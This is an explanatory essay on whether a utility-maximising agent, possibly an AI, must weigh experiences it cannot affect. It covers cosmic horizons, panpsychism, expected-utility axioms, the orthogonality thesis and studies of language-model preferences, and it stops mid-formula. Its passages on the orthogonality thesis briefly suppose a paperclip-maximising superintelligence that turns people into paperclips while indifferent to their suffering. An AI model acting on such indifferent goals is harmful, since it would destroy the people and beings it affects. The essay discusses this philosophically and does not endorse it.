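# Whether a utility-maximising agent must count experiences in systems it cannot influence

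## The question and the ideas it rests on

Whether an agent must count experience it cannot influence is a question for both ethics and decision theory, the study of rational choice. "Experience" here means phenomenal consciousness, which a thing has if there is something it is like to be that thing. A thirsty dog has experience in this sense, and a bucket presumably does not. Most writing about duties to conscious beings concerns ones that people can feed, hurt or leave alone. But some experience may be beyond anyone's help, and most of it probably is if panpsychism, the view that all basic physical things have some simple kind of experience, is true.

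Suppose an agent, a person or a machine, controls a dam. Heavy rain is coming, and the agent must decide tonight whether to open the floodgate. Opening it will flood a farmer's lower field, but keeping it shut leaves a small chance that the reservoir will overflow into a village. In a galaxy 20 billion light years away, there may be creatures in great pain or great contentment, but nothing the agent does tonight will ever affect them. If panpsychists are right, each electron in the reservoir also has experiences, and every litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁶ electrons. The agent can send those electrons downhill or keep them where they are, but it is unclear whether either choice would be better for them.

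### Three ways of being out of reach

The galaxy is out of reach because no causal path leads to it. Nothing travels faster than light, so a signal that leaves the dam tonight can only ever reach a limited region of space and time, called its future light cone. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so the gap between the signal and a very distant galaxy grows too fast for the signal ever to cross it. If space did not expand, the signal would eventually reach any galaxy. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years from Earth, in today's distances, while the observable universe extends to 46.4 billion. The cube of the ratio of these radii gives the share of observable galaxies that anyone starting from here could ever affect, about 4.5 percent. About three more galaxies move out of range each year. Astronomers can photograph many galaxies past the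 limit. As Davis (2025) explains in *The Expanding Universe*, they see these galaxies by light that set out billions of years ago and will never see them as they are now.

These figures assume that dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Davis mentions hints from recent surveys that it may vary over time, and Ord grants that the limits would need recalculating if the expansion were not accelerating. The claim about the past is more secure, because no likely revision of cosmology would let the agent at the dam relieve pain that someone felt in 1350.

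The electrons in the reservoir are well inside the light cone, and the agent moves vast numbers of them, but it may still be unable to change their experience. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, point out that everything people do alters the paths of countless particles, but this does not mean that anyone can alter how well the particles fare. Suppose an electron's experience depends on its mass. The mass stays the same wherever the water takes the electron, so perhaps the experience does too.

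The agent might also change the experience without knowing whether it has made it better or worse. Opening the gate might relieve or torment trillions of trillions of electrons, and nobody knows what evidence could distinguish the two. Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, call it a "disquieting result" that a huge, morally significant population is close at hand and people can only carry on as before.

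An agent that cannot tell whether it is causing relief or torment still makes the world better or worse by an unknown amount, and someone might one day find out which. Distance is a different obstacle, because learning more will not let an agent affect experiences outside its future light cone, the region its actions can reach without exceeding the speed of light.

### Utility functions and what they cover

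A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Usually the agent does not know which outcome an act will bring about. The expected utility of an act *A* is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability if the agent does *A*:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act for which this sum is highest.

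In the dam example, suppose the utility is 0 if nothing floods, −10 if the field floods and −300 if the village floods. Opening the gate floods the field for certain, with no risk to the village, so its expected utility is −10. Keeping it shut carries a 5 percent chance of flooding the village, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−300) = −15. The agent therefore opens the gate. If the utility of the village flooding is −150 instead, the three outcomes keep the same order, but the expected utility of keeping the gate shut rises to −7.5, so the agent keeps it shut.

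An agent's ranking of its acts depends on the order of the outcomes' utilities and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not on the zero point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that an agent can multiply all its utilities by the same positive number, or add the same number to each, without changing how it ranks its acts.

Utility can be interpreted in several ways. For the classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, it was pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now use it to represent preferences, selfish or otherwise, and the philosopher John Broome uses it to represent which outcomes are objectively better. If utility represents preferences, an agent whose utility function gives no weight to a galaxy full of pain doesn't care about that pain, but has made no error in arithmetic. On Broome's interpretation,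 the same agent is mistaken about how good the outcomes are, if the pain is bad.

An outcome can include more than the village. An agent may assign utilities to entire histories of the universe, including the distant galaxy, so its utility function covers a great deal that it will never affect. An agent can also be built to value only things it could affect. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* describes an agent that lives inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The agent values gliders, small patterns that crawl across the grid, but its utility function counts only those inside its forward light cone, the region its actions could reach. Gliders outside the cone have no value to the agent, in addition to being beyond its influence.

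### Panpsychism

Panpsychism is the view that the fundamental physical things have some form of conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* explains that a panpsychist can believe a rock's most basic parts have experience without believing that the rock itself has a mind. Some panpsychists do believe that the rock is conscious as well.

The best-known modern argument for it derives from Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), and the astronomer Arthur Eddington independently reached much the same idea that year. Physicists explain mass by what it does, which is to make a body resist a push and attract other bodies. They explain charge the same way, by saying that like charges repel. Russell's followers think all of physics is like this. In their view, physicists have successfully described how matter behaves but have left open what it is in itself.

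People know consciousness from the inside, on the other hand, but nobody has managed to derive it from a description of behaviour. Russellian panpsychists address both puzzles by proposing that experience is the inner nature of matter. On this view, what physicists describe from outside as mass or charge is, in itself, some very simple kind of experience. Human consciousness comes from these simpler experiences, so it did not have to arise from wholly unconscious matter as brains evolved.

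Someone who accepts that physics leaves this gap can fill it with something other than experience. Panprotopsychists, for instance, fill it with properties that are not experiences but yield experience when they combine in the right way. If they are right, an electron has no experiences. So the Russellian argument makes panpsychism a serious candidate, but much more argument is needed to show that the reservoir is full of subjects.

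Panpsychists also disagree about which things are fundamental. Micropsychism holds that they are the smallest constituents of matter, perhaps electrons and quarks, and that facts about large things depend on facts about these. According to cosmopsychism, the universe as a whole is the fundamental conscious thing, and everything smaller depends on it. If micropsychism is true, a single bucket of water from the dam's reservoir contains vastly more subjects than there have ever been human beings. If cosmopsychism is true, the subject that matters most may be the universe itself, which includes the dam, the village and the unreachable galaxy, and it is hard to say which part of its experience the agent cannot influence.

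Panexperientialism is the form of panpsychism on which the basic units of nature have experience but need not think. David Ray Griffin coined the name while developing the philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead, who believed that the world consists of events, which he called occasions, and that each has some extremely faint mentality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on panpsychism treats "panpsychism" and "panexperientialism" as equivalent because hardly any panpsychist today believes that electrons have hopes or opinions.

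### Counting in value and counting in choice

Two complete histories of the universe could differ only in whether the creatures of a far galaxy live in agony or are content. Almost anyone would say that the history with the contented creatures is better. The creatures' experiences count in the sense that they affect how good the world is.

It is a further claim that the experience counts when deciding what to do. The agent at the dam is not choosing between those two histories, because opening or shutting the gate does not change which one is real. Philosophers call a theory of which outcomes are better than others an axiology. To decide what to do, an agent also needs to know which outcomes are available and how likely each act is to bring them about.

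People confuse the two claims. They may suppose that the agent must take the galaxy's pain into account tonight because the pain is terrible, or conclude that the pain does not matter because it makes no difference tonight. Neither inference is valid without a further premise, and most of the dispute over experiences the agent cannot affect is about what that premise could be. Gottlieb and Fischer separate the claims when they suggest that electrons may be like "sentient aliens outside our light cone", which are proper objects of moral concern but have no bearing on what anyone should do.

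### The two questions

The distinction leaves two questions, and an answer to one does not fix the answer to the other.

The question is whether an agent that chooses by maximising a utility function, artificial or not, should give moral weight to experience in matter or in places no agent can reach. Some philosophers hold that any agent that fully understood what suffering is like would be irrational not to care about it. Others reply that rationality concerns how an agent pursues its aims, not which aims it has. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, which describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. *Boundaries of Consideration* (Godfrey-Smith 2023) states sentientism as the principle that "all and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration". Those who accept this principle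 can argue that panpsychism, the view that experience is present throughout matter, gives moral standing to matter everywhere. Their opponents answer that moral standing requires more than bare experience, such as the capacity for pleasure and pain, and that particles probably lack it, so panpsychism would change little about which things have moral standing.

One argument for letting the agent ignore experiences it cannot affect is that their value is the same whichever act it chooses, and so cancels out of every choice. This relies on a principle called separability. The argument fails on theories such as average utilitarianism, which judges a world by the average welfare of everyone in it. On such theories, the welfare of what *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) calls a "background population" can change which act is best. The argument can also fail for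 a risk-averse agent, since how big a gamble it should take may depend on how much good or bad it thinks there is elsewhere. A more drastic proposal, the causal domain restriction, has the agent evaluate only the part of the world it can causally affect and assign no number to the rest. Some decision theorists doubt that distant systems are beyond the agent's influence. If those systems contain agents who reason as it does, its choice may be evidence of theirs, or may even settle what they choose, although no signal will ever pass between them.

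## Whether rationality requires an artificial agent to value experience at all

Whether unreachable experience cancels out of a choice matters only for an agent that values experience. An agent whose only goal is as many paperclips as possible would ignore both the pain in the distant galaxy and the pain of anyone drowning in the village. If every agent must value experience, this agent is making some kind of mistake.

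"Must" can express a demand of rationality or a demand of morality. A woman who wants to catch the nine o'clock train, knows when it leaves and sets out at ten is irrational, because she has failed by her own standards. A burglar who plans a theft perfectly can meet his own standards, although theft is wrong. A machine could be as rational as the burglar without meeting any moral demand.

### What consistent preferences require

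In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about when an agent's preferences fit a utility function. Their agent chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, so keeping the floodgate shut is one: a 95 percent chance that nothing floods and a 5 percent chance that the village does. Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 (2013), in *Decision Theory FAQ*, a guide for readers of the online forum LessWrong, list the theorem's four axioms:

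- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it prefers *A* to *C*.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between *B* and a gamble that yields *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise.
- *Independence*: if it prefers *A* to *B*, it also prefers a chance of *A* to the same chance of *B*, when both gambles yield the same *C* the rest of the time.

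If the agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function for which

$$A \succeq B \iff EU(A) \ge EU(B)$$

In words, the agent likes *A* at least as much as *B* exactly when *A* has at least as high an expected utility.

Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, the continuity axiom guarantees a probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble with probability *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. That *p* is the outcome's utility. By the independence axiom, the agent is also indifferent between a lottery and the same lottery with each outcome replaced by its matching gamble. Every lottery therefore reduces to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery where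 that chance is higher.

The agent at the dam had utilities of 0 for no flood, −10 for a flooded field and −300 for a flooded village. On the new scale the flooded field gets 290/300, or about 0.967. So the agent is indifferent between losing the field and a gamble with a 96.7 percent chance of no flood. Keeping the gate shut gives only a 95 percent chance, so the agent opens the gate, as before.

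An agent that breaks these rules can end up worse off by its own standards. Suppose it prefers novel *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If it owns *z*, it will pay a cent to swap it for *y*, another to swap *y* for *x*, and a third to get *z* back. It then has the book it started with and three cents less, and its preferences would lead it to repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. Some philosophers reject completeness because they doubt that every pair of goods is comparable, and many people's choices violate independence in a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. But dropping an axiom only lets more agents count as rational, so it cannot help show that rationality requires caring about experience.

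The axioms put no limit on what the agent prefers. Suppose its utility function is

$$U(o) = V(o) + w\,E(o)$$

where *V* measures flood damage, *E* measures how good or bad all the experience in the universe is, and *w* is the weight the agent gives to experience. The agent satisfies all four axioms if *w* is 1. It also satisfies them if *w* is 0 and it ignores experience, or if *w* is −1 and it welcomes agony. *Completeness* does require it to have some attitude to the galaxy's pain, if its outcomes include the galaxy, but indifference is enough. Anyone who tests AI systems for consistency faces the same limit. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a language model could pass every test of this kind and still have a "terrible" utility function.

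### Burger-choosing Jane

To illustrate a simple rule of choice, crazy88 and Muehlhauser describe a diner called Jane. She can order monkfish, which is wonderful from a good chef and terrible from a bad one, order a hamburger, which almost any chef can make, or skip the main course. Jane knows nothing about the chef, but the hamburger is better than going hungry whoever is cooking, so she has no reason to skip the main course.

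The philosopher David Pearce objected in the comments that Jane is irrational to order the burger, because she has discounted a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. In his posts, which appear in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he argues that full rationality means giving impartial weight to every first-person perspective.

Pearce starts from the premise that a rational agent must represent the world accurately. Jane's senses put her at the centre of everything, and natural selection favoured creatures who saw things that way, but scientifically, her position is not special. In his view, the cow's terror is as real as Jane's appetite, and she ranks it lower only because she feels her appetite directly and grasps the terror dimly. He compares her to a woman tempted to raid her pension fund, who cannot feel her older self's wish to avoid poverty but would be foolish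 to ignore it.

Someone could accept all this and still ask why an accurate belief about the cow should change what Jane orders. Pearce answers that being disturbing is part of what agony is, so a person who knows about it and is not disturbed has not fully understood it. He mentions mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel a touch on their own skin when they see someone else being touched, and asks why they don't hurt each other.

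Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, replied that Pearce was building one particular morality into the word "rational". As LessWrong's readers used the word, a rational agent forms accurate beliefs and picks the acts that score best on its own utility function, whatever that is. Jane wants dinner and has no false beliefs about being special. Yudkowsky added that a machine devoted to making paperclips could learn exactly why people find pain so compelling, if that helped it to make paperclips, but that knowledge would not motivate it. Another reader imagined "Cow Satan", who has studied slaughter for centuries and virtually experienced it, yet gives the cow's preference no weight.

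Yudkowsky is right about the word "rational". Pearce granted that people can define it to exclude everyone else's preferences, though he saw no good reason to. Pearce's claim about understanding is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on definitions. If nobody can fully grasp agony and stay indifferent to it, then Cow Satan is impossible, as Pearce maintained, and the paperclip machine doesn't fully understand agony.

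It is hard to say what would count as evidence against Pearce's claim that understanding what others feel is enough to prevent cruelty. One reader described burning ants with a magnifying glass, being sure that the ants were suffering, and enjoying it partly for that reason. Pearce replied that the enjoyment had distorted the reader's understanding of what the ants felt. If every case of cruelty counts as a failure to understand, no case can show whether understanding is enough to prevent cruelty.

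The claim also does not cover some machines. Pearce accepted that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn cows and people into paperclips with no insight into what this was like for them. In *Consciousness*, Vinding builds on Pearce's work and argues that an entity with no experience of its own cannot know what the word "suffering" refers to. Such an entity could still satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, but on this view it would lack some knowledge that it could not gain by reasoning.

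Even Pearce wrote that an ideally rational agent need not consider suffering beyond her cosmological horizon before acting, because nothing she does will affect it, though she may prefer that it not exist. He would therefore let the agent at the dam disregard the galaxy. But he makes no such exception for the electrons in the reservoir, which are local. If they have interests that the agent can affect, his principle covers them.

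### Intelligence and final goals

Consistency doesn't require an agent to value experience, and Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that high intelligence need not lead it to do so either. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent could have any amount of this skill and still pursue paperclips, if its desire for them were strong enough to override everything else. He allows for some exceptions, such as goals too complicated for a simple mind to hold. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so it leaves open how often a particular way of building AI would produce an indifferent one.

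Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, have a reason to doubt the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligent agent would be very good at discovering truths. If it is true that suffering is bad, the agent would presumably find this out, just as it would find out that species evolved, and it might then act on it. The LessWrong post *the domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths are self-motivating, they rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence that Bostrom thinks possible.

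Internalism is the view that moral beliefs necessarily motivate the people who hold them. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the orthogonality thesis against an argument that combines realism with internalism, and against a separate argument that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other.

The realist argument needs a strong form of internalism, on which moral beliefs override competing desires. If a moral belief brings only some motivation, an agent with a slight desire to relieve pain and an enormous desire for paperclips would make paperclips. Even an agent that always acted on the moral truth would value the experience of electrons only if such experience really matters, and realists can disagree about whether it does.

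### What the designers must decide

If rationality does not make a machine value experience, its values depend largely on how people build it, and the moral obligation to count experiences falls on those people. Someone who sets *w* to zero has made a moral choice, even if the machine has not.

Panpsychism makes that choice harder. The opening poster in the LessWrong thread *A Basic Problem of Ethics* finds panpsychism plausible and considers what might follow from it. Peter Singer has described moral concern as a circle that expands to include more beings, and if all matter has experience, the circle should eventually include all matter. People can talk to each other, spot lies and empathise, but they can't do any of this with a rock. The poster wonders whether people would have to rely on an AI to extend their moral intuitions to the rest of matter, and how they could tell whether it had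 done so correctly.

One reader suggested dropping the word "consciousness" and asking which physical property of atoms would make anyone care about them. The reader thought that if people can't predict anything from the claim that atoms are conscious, they should stop worrying about it for now. The reply was that people care about themselves without knowing which physical properties make them who they are.

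Another reader cared about preferences and was not much concerned about anything that lacked them. This would probably exclude rocks, but someone still has to decide what has a preference. A short program can print the words "I prefer", and nobody would mind stopping it. The reader conceded that there was no easy answer and had second thoughts later in the thread. Smashing a robot vacuum cleaner seemed harmless, although it would frustrate the machine's apparent preference for clean floors. A video game character that learned from rewards seemed more likely to matter, because it might have something like experience. The reader had therefore not fully replaced experience with preferences.

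Someone else was content to leave the question to future superintelligences. They may well be better at answering it, but the poster was worried about depending on them. People who cannot check an AI's answer today will not find it easier when the AI is far cleverer than they are, and an AI that places no value on experience would have little reason to investigate the question for them.

The same reader expected humans to do well anyway under an AI that followed their coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The reader argued that most people reject Singer's demanding altruism, so the AI should devote a lot of resources to humans even if panpsychism is true. But if people learned that matter is full of experience, they might care about it, and their present lack of interest in electrons is weak evidence that they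 would not.

### Writing experience into a utility function

If the designers decide that experience should count, and so set *w* above zero, they still have to define *E*. An agent learns about the world through instruments such as cameras and gauges, so it needs a rule that takes a physical description of the universe and returns a number for how good or bad the experience in it is. Designers can write such a rule for gliders in the Game of Life, because a glider is an exact pattern of cells, but there is no agreed pattern for experience.

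A reader of *A Basic Problem of Ethics* suggested that simplicity might favour the view that everything is conscious, since otherwise there must be a rule that separates conscious things from the rest. Another reader objected that the same argument would make everything a computer. The first replied that people can check whether a thing computes by trying to use it as a computer, and asked whether there was a comparable test for experience, but nobody in the thread had one.

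On the Russellian view, ordinary measurement could never test which things have experience, because two theories could agree about everything matter does and still disagree about which things have experience. Training a machine learning system on people's reports of how they feel wouldn't solve this, because a rule that attributes experience only to brains could fit those reports as well as a rule that attributes it to all matter. The data would not show which rule the system had learned, or whether that rule was correct.

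The designers could give each rule a probability and have the agent average over them. But measurements that fit every rule equally well would not change those probabilities, and very small average weights could determine the agent's choices. If an electron's experience counted on average for 10⁻²⁰ as much as a person's, the electrons in a litre of water would together count for as much as about three million people.

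A rule for *E* must also specify how to add up experiences. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists questions that remain open even for familiar kinds of pain. Could two equally intense pains differ in how conscious they are, and would that affect how bad they are? If several overlapping subjects share one experience, does that experience count once or several times? The last question is pressing for a panpsychist who thinks that a brain and its particles all have experience.

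There may be no sharp boundary between systems that warrant moral concern and those that don't. Open Philanthropy (2016) published notes of a conversation between Muehlhauser and Brian Tomasik, who extends some moral concern even to basic physics. Muehlhauser does not think that sea slugs, for example, warrant some of his concern merely because they are a finite distance from the things he cares about. If he is right, designers would have to decide how far concern should extend even if they had a complete physical theory.

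### Whether present AI systems maximise utility

Developers do not write a utility function of this kind into a large language model, and researchers disagree about how far training produces something similar. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The functions fitted larger models better, and in the largest the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, as in the money pump, was below 1 percent. These models also picked the option with the highest fitted utility in over 60 percent of open-ended questions. Later studies found less consistent preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, improved one option in seven steps while holding the alternative fixed. In 41 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 never became less likely to choose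 the improving option, and this rose to 59 percent when the model reasoned first. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that the rates at which models trade off outcomes, such as lives in different regions, shift by a median factor of 2.47 between tasks such as writing a news article and writing a Reddit post. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges favoured the work for outcomes the models ranked highly only 51.2 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, although urging the models to do well improved their work. The models in these studies had fairly orderly preferences when asked to choose, but those preferences poorly predicted how they acted in other tasks. If a model like these gives some weight to experience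 in matter, the weight may well depend on what it has been asked to write.

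## The view that experience in matter has moral standing

Designers who want an agent to value experience have to decide whether that includes the experience of an electron, if it has any. There is a short argument for including it:

1. Electrons and other fundamental physical things have experience.
2. Anything that has experience has moral standing, which means that it matters morally for its own sake.
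3. Therefore electrons and other fundamental physical things have moral standing.

Micropsychists, who attribute experience to the smallest constituents of matter, already accept the first premise. Zakeri concludes in *What are the Ethical Implications of Panpsychism?* that their view gives particles moral standing. The second premise is more contentious, since many philosophers think that a being matters only if it can feel good or bad. Someone who agrees can still reach the conclusion, but must first show that electrons have pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

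### Which kinds of experience matter

Sentientists tie moral standing to experience but disagree about what kind of experience it takes. Roelofs and Kuske define three versions of the view:

- *Broad sentientism*: a being has moral standing if and only if it is capable of some form of experience.
- *Narrow sentientism*: a being has moral standing if and only if it is capable of experience with valence.
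- *Motivational sentientism*: a being has moral standing if and only if it is capable of experience that gives it reasons to act. Pleasure and pain do this, but a conscious desire might do it too, even in a being that never feels good or bad.

The philosopher David Chalmers imagines such beings and calls them Vulcans. Suppose a Vulcan has spent ten years mapping a coastline and very much wants to finish, but someone burns the map. The Vulcan feels no distress. A narrow sentientist has to say that it has no moral standing, so nobody has wronged it. Broad and motivational sentientists can say that it has lost something it cared about.

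If broad sentientism is true, the electrons in the reservoir matter morally if they have any experience at all. Some panpsychists, called universalists, believe that every object and every collection of objects is conscious. If they are also broad sentientists, they must give moral standing to the bucket, the dam, and the two taken together. Roelofs and Kuske note that environmental philosophers have discussed an ethic that includes everything and have usually rejected it as unworkable.

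### Two routes to an electron's welfare

Gottlieb and Fischer assume that every welfare subject, meaning a being whose life can go better or worse for it, has moral standing. They therefore need to show that an electron is a welfare subject. One route is what they call the phenomenal theory, on which any being capable of experience is a welfare subject. If that theory and panpsychism are both true, an electron is a welfare subject and so has moral standing.

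They test the phenomenal theory on an imaginary man called Grey. He can have only one kind of experience, seeing a still, uniform grey field, and he finds it neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It is hard to see how Grey's life could go well or badly. If it can't, he is conscious without being a welfare subject, and the theory is false.

Gottlieb and Fischer reply that this depends on what welfare is. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse, so on their view Grey has no welfare. Objective list theorists think that several things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, and they usually include knowledge. Matt Duncan argues that having an experience is itself a way of knowing something. If he is right, Grey knows what his grey field is like, and on theories that count knowledge, this is a small good in his life.

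This defence of Grey's moral standing depends on both an objective list theory and Duncan's account of knowledge, and many philosophers reject one or the other. Gottlieb and Fischer accept that some reasonable combinations of views imply that Grey has no moral standing. They also see no reason to think that electrons' experience is as limited as Grey's, because panpsychists disagree about how many kinds of basic experience there are.

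The other route starts from the valenced state theory, on which welfare subjects are beings that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. An electron that can feel pain would be a welfare subject on either theory, so this route doesn't require a view about Grey.

### The argument that particles have valence

An electron has no nerves or face, so its behaviour is a poor guide to whether it can feel pain. Gottlieb and Fischer argue instead from the reasons people have for being panpsychists. Russellian panpsychists hope to derive human consciousness from the experiences of particles, since nobody has derived it from physics alone. If they are right, someone who knew what every particle in a brain was experiencing, and how the particles fitted together, could in principle work out what the whole person was experiencing.

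The philosopher Pat Lewtas drew two constraints from this. Panpsychists should not give particles richer experiences than the explanation needs, but the explanation must not have gaps. When a woman watches a pink and yellow sunset, her electrons need not see sunsets, but their experiences must have enough in common with hers for the pink and yellow to follow from them. This limits how simple the electrons' experiences can be.

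Now suppose she falls down the stairs and breaks her leg. If her particles had only neutral experiences, such as faint glimmers of colour, someone could know all about those glimmers and their arrangement and apparently still be unable to deduce that she was in agony. The panpsychist would face the same kind of gap that made physicalism unsatisfying. Gottlieb and Fischer therefore think that the particles' experiences probably have some form of valence. Roelofs and Kuske call this the Genetic Argument, because it traces the origin of human pleasure and pain to the particles.

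Some philosophers have tried to explain valence in terms of something else. Chris Heathwood, for example, thinks a sensation is unpleasant because the person having it wants it to stop. Gottlieb and Fischer answer that people who reject reductive accounts of experience have no obvious reason to accept one for valence. But Roelofs and Kuske suggest that a panpsychist could consistently deny that experience comes from non-experience while allowing that pain comes from simpler experiences that don't hurt. That position is less attractive if Itay Shani is right that feelings, not colours, are the most basic experiences.

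Even if the argument works, it does not show that the electrons in a broken leg or an aching brain are suffering. The same electron could contribute to the woman's pain today and to her enjoyment of a sunset next week. If the electron's own experience never changes, that experience must be able to form part of both.

### How much an electron would matter

Something can have moral standing and still matter very little. Unitarians, of whom Peter Singer is the best known, hold that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Others hold the hierarchical view that the same amount of welfare counts for more in a being of higher moral status.

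Gottlieb and Fischer show that hierarchical and unitarian views can lead to the same decision. Suppose five humans and 2,500 pigs are each about to spend ten minutes in pain, and there is time to help only one group. On a hierarchical view, relief might be worth 5 units of welfare to each individual, with a pig's welfare counting a thousandth as much as a human's. A unitarian would not discount the pigs' welfare but might think each pig has less at stake, perhaps 0.005 units.

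| View | Group | Welfare at stake for each | Status weight | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Humans | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Hierarchical | Pigs | 5 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 12.5 |
| Unitarian | Humans | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Unitarian | Pigs | 0.005 | 1 | 2,500 | 12.5 |

With these illustrative figures, both sides help the humans, but both would switch to the pigs if there were more than 5,000 of them. A fixed discount of either kind favours the humans only while the other group is small enough, and electrons vastly outnumber humans.

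A hierarchical view also needs a reason for the discount. The philosopher Shelly Kagan bases status partly on how much welfare a being is capable of. Gottlieb and Fischer find this strange, since a pig would lose out once for having less welfare and again because the welfare it has counts for less.

Gottlieb and Fischer explore the idea that moral status depends on whether a being is replaceable. A new rosemary bush fully makes up for one that has died, but a new child does not make up for the loss of another. If electrons are replaceable and people are not, the duties people owe each other might leave no room for electrons. But it is hard to say what makes a child irreplaceable. It can't be consciousness if electrons are conscious too. If it is self-consciousness, then young infants are probably replaceable, which is hard to accept. Many philosophers also think that all experience involves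 some awareness of oneself, in which case electrons may have that as well. A more promising difference, which Gottlieb and Fischer do not consider, is that any two electrons are exactly alike, while no two infants are.

The unitarian's way of favouring humans may work even less well. Gottlieb and Fischer divide a being's capacity for welfare into its welfare range, which is how well or badly it can fare at one time, and its lifespan. An electron's welfare range may be tiny, but physicists have never seen an electron decay, and most are about as old as the universe, which is 13.8 billion years, or more than 170 million human lifetimes of 80 years. An electron with a 170-millionth of a human's welfare range would already have had as much capacity for welfare as a human has in a lifetime.

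Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that if electrons can have any welfare, they can have "wildly more than humans". This follows only if an electron lasts long enough to make up for how small its welfare range may be. They also rely on Lewtas's argument that an electron has its experience continuously, just as it always has the same mass. But an experience that is constant for that reason may never get better or worse. Gottlieb and Fischer define a welfare subject as a being that can be made better or worse off, and it is unclear how anyone could do that to an electron with such an experience. Lewtas's argument, which gives electrons their long experiences, therefore also casts some doubt on whether they are welfare subjects. Gottlieb and Fischer still find it plausible that electrons matter.

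### Mind as a matter of degree

Brian Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that matter has a hidden inner nature. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he argues that consciousness comes in degrees and has no natural cutoff.

Tomasik compares a hand that jerks away from a hot stove with two protons that repel each other. Described abstractly, each is a system that withdraws when a certain condition holds. The hand is vastly more complicated, but that is a difference of degree. Someone might object that the reflex is unconscious, and that pain begins only when the signal spreads through the rest of the brain. Tomasik answers that the protons' repulsion can spread too, affecting nearby particles and leaving traces that a physicist could find later. He thinks suffering also comes in degrees, so physical processes may contain extremely faint traces of it.

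Many things that come in degrees can be entirely absent. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but a man with a full head of hair is not slightly bald. Similarly, protons could have no mind at all even though there is no sharp boundary between brains and protons.

Tomasik has an answer to this, because he does not think panpsychism is true or false in the ordinary way. He regards it as a moral attitude towards physical processes. When he notices that a water droplet, like him, takes in influences from its surroundings and responds to them, he feels a little empathy for it. Someone who notices the same likeness and feels nothing has not made a factual mistake, so Tomasik's argument may not persuade them.

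### How small weights and small credences come to dominate

Tomasik estimates that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, and that there are about 10¹⁰ humans. Let *w* be the moral weight of an atom's experience, where a person's counts as 1. The atoms together outweigh the humans if

$$10^{80} \times w > 10^{10}, \quad \text{that is, if } w > 10^{-70}$$

Tomasik notes that the comparison needs adjusting for what each being is going through, since a person in agony counts for far more than one with an itch. Adjustments of that size hardly change the result. Counting only the 4.5 percent of observable galaxies that are within reach also makes little difference, raising the threshold to roughly 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹. The Earth alone contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, which together outweigh its human population if *w* is above 10⁻⁴⁰. Most people would say that an atom matters very little,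 if at all, but could not say whether its weight is closer to 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻⁹⁰.

An agent that doubts whether atoms matter at all can end up in the same position. Suppose it gives a probability *p* to their having moral standing, with weight *w* if they do. In an expected-utility calculation, their expected total weight is

$$p \times w \times 10^{80}$$

Only the product of *p* and *w* affects this total. An agent that is certain each atom has a weight of 10⁻⁶⁰ gets a total of 10²⁰, which is ten billion times the human total. It gets the same total if it thinks there is only a 10⁻²⁰ chance that atoms matter, but that each has a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰ if they do. In the second case, the atoms dominate unless the agent puts the chance below 10⁻³⁰. Such confidence would be hard to justify on a disputed question in the philosophy of mind.

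Tomasik thinks that the imbalance is even greater over time. He allows intelligent life at most 10²⁰⁰ years. After that, empty space may go on fluctuating for around

$$10^{10^{10^{56}}}$$

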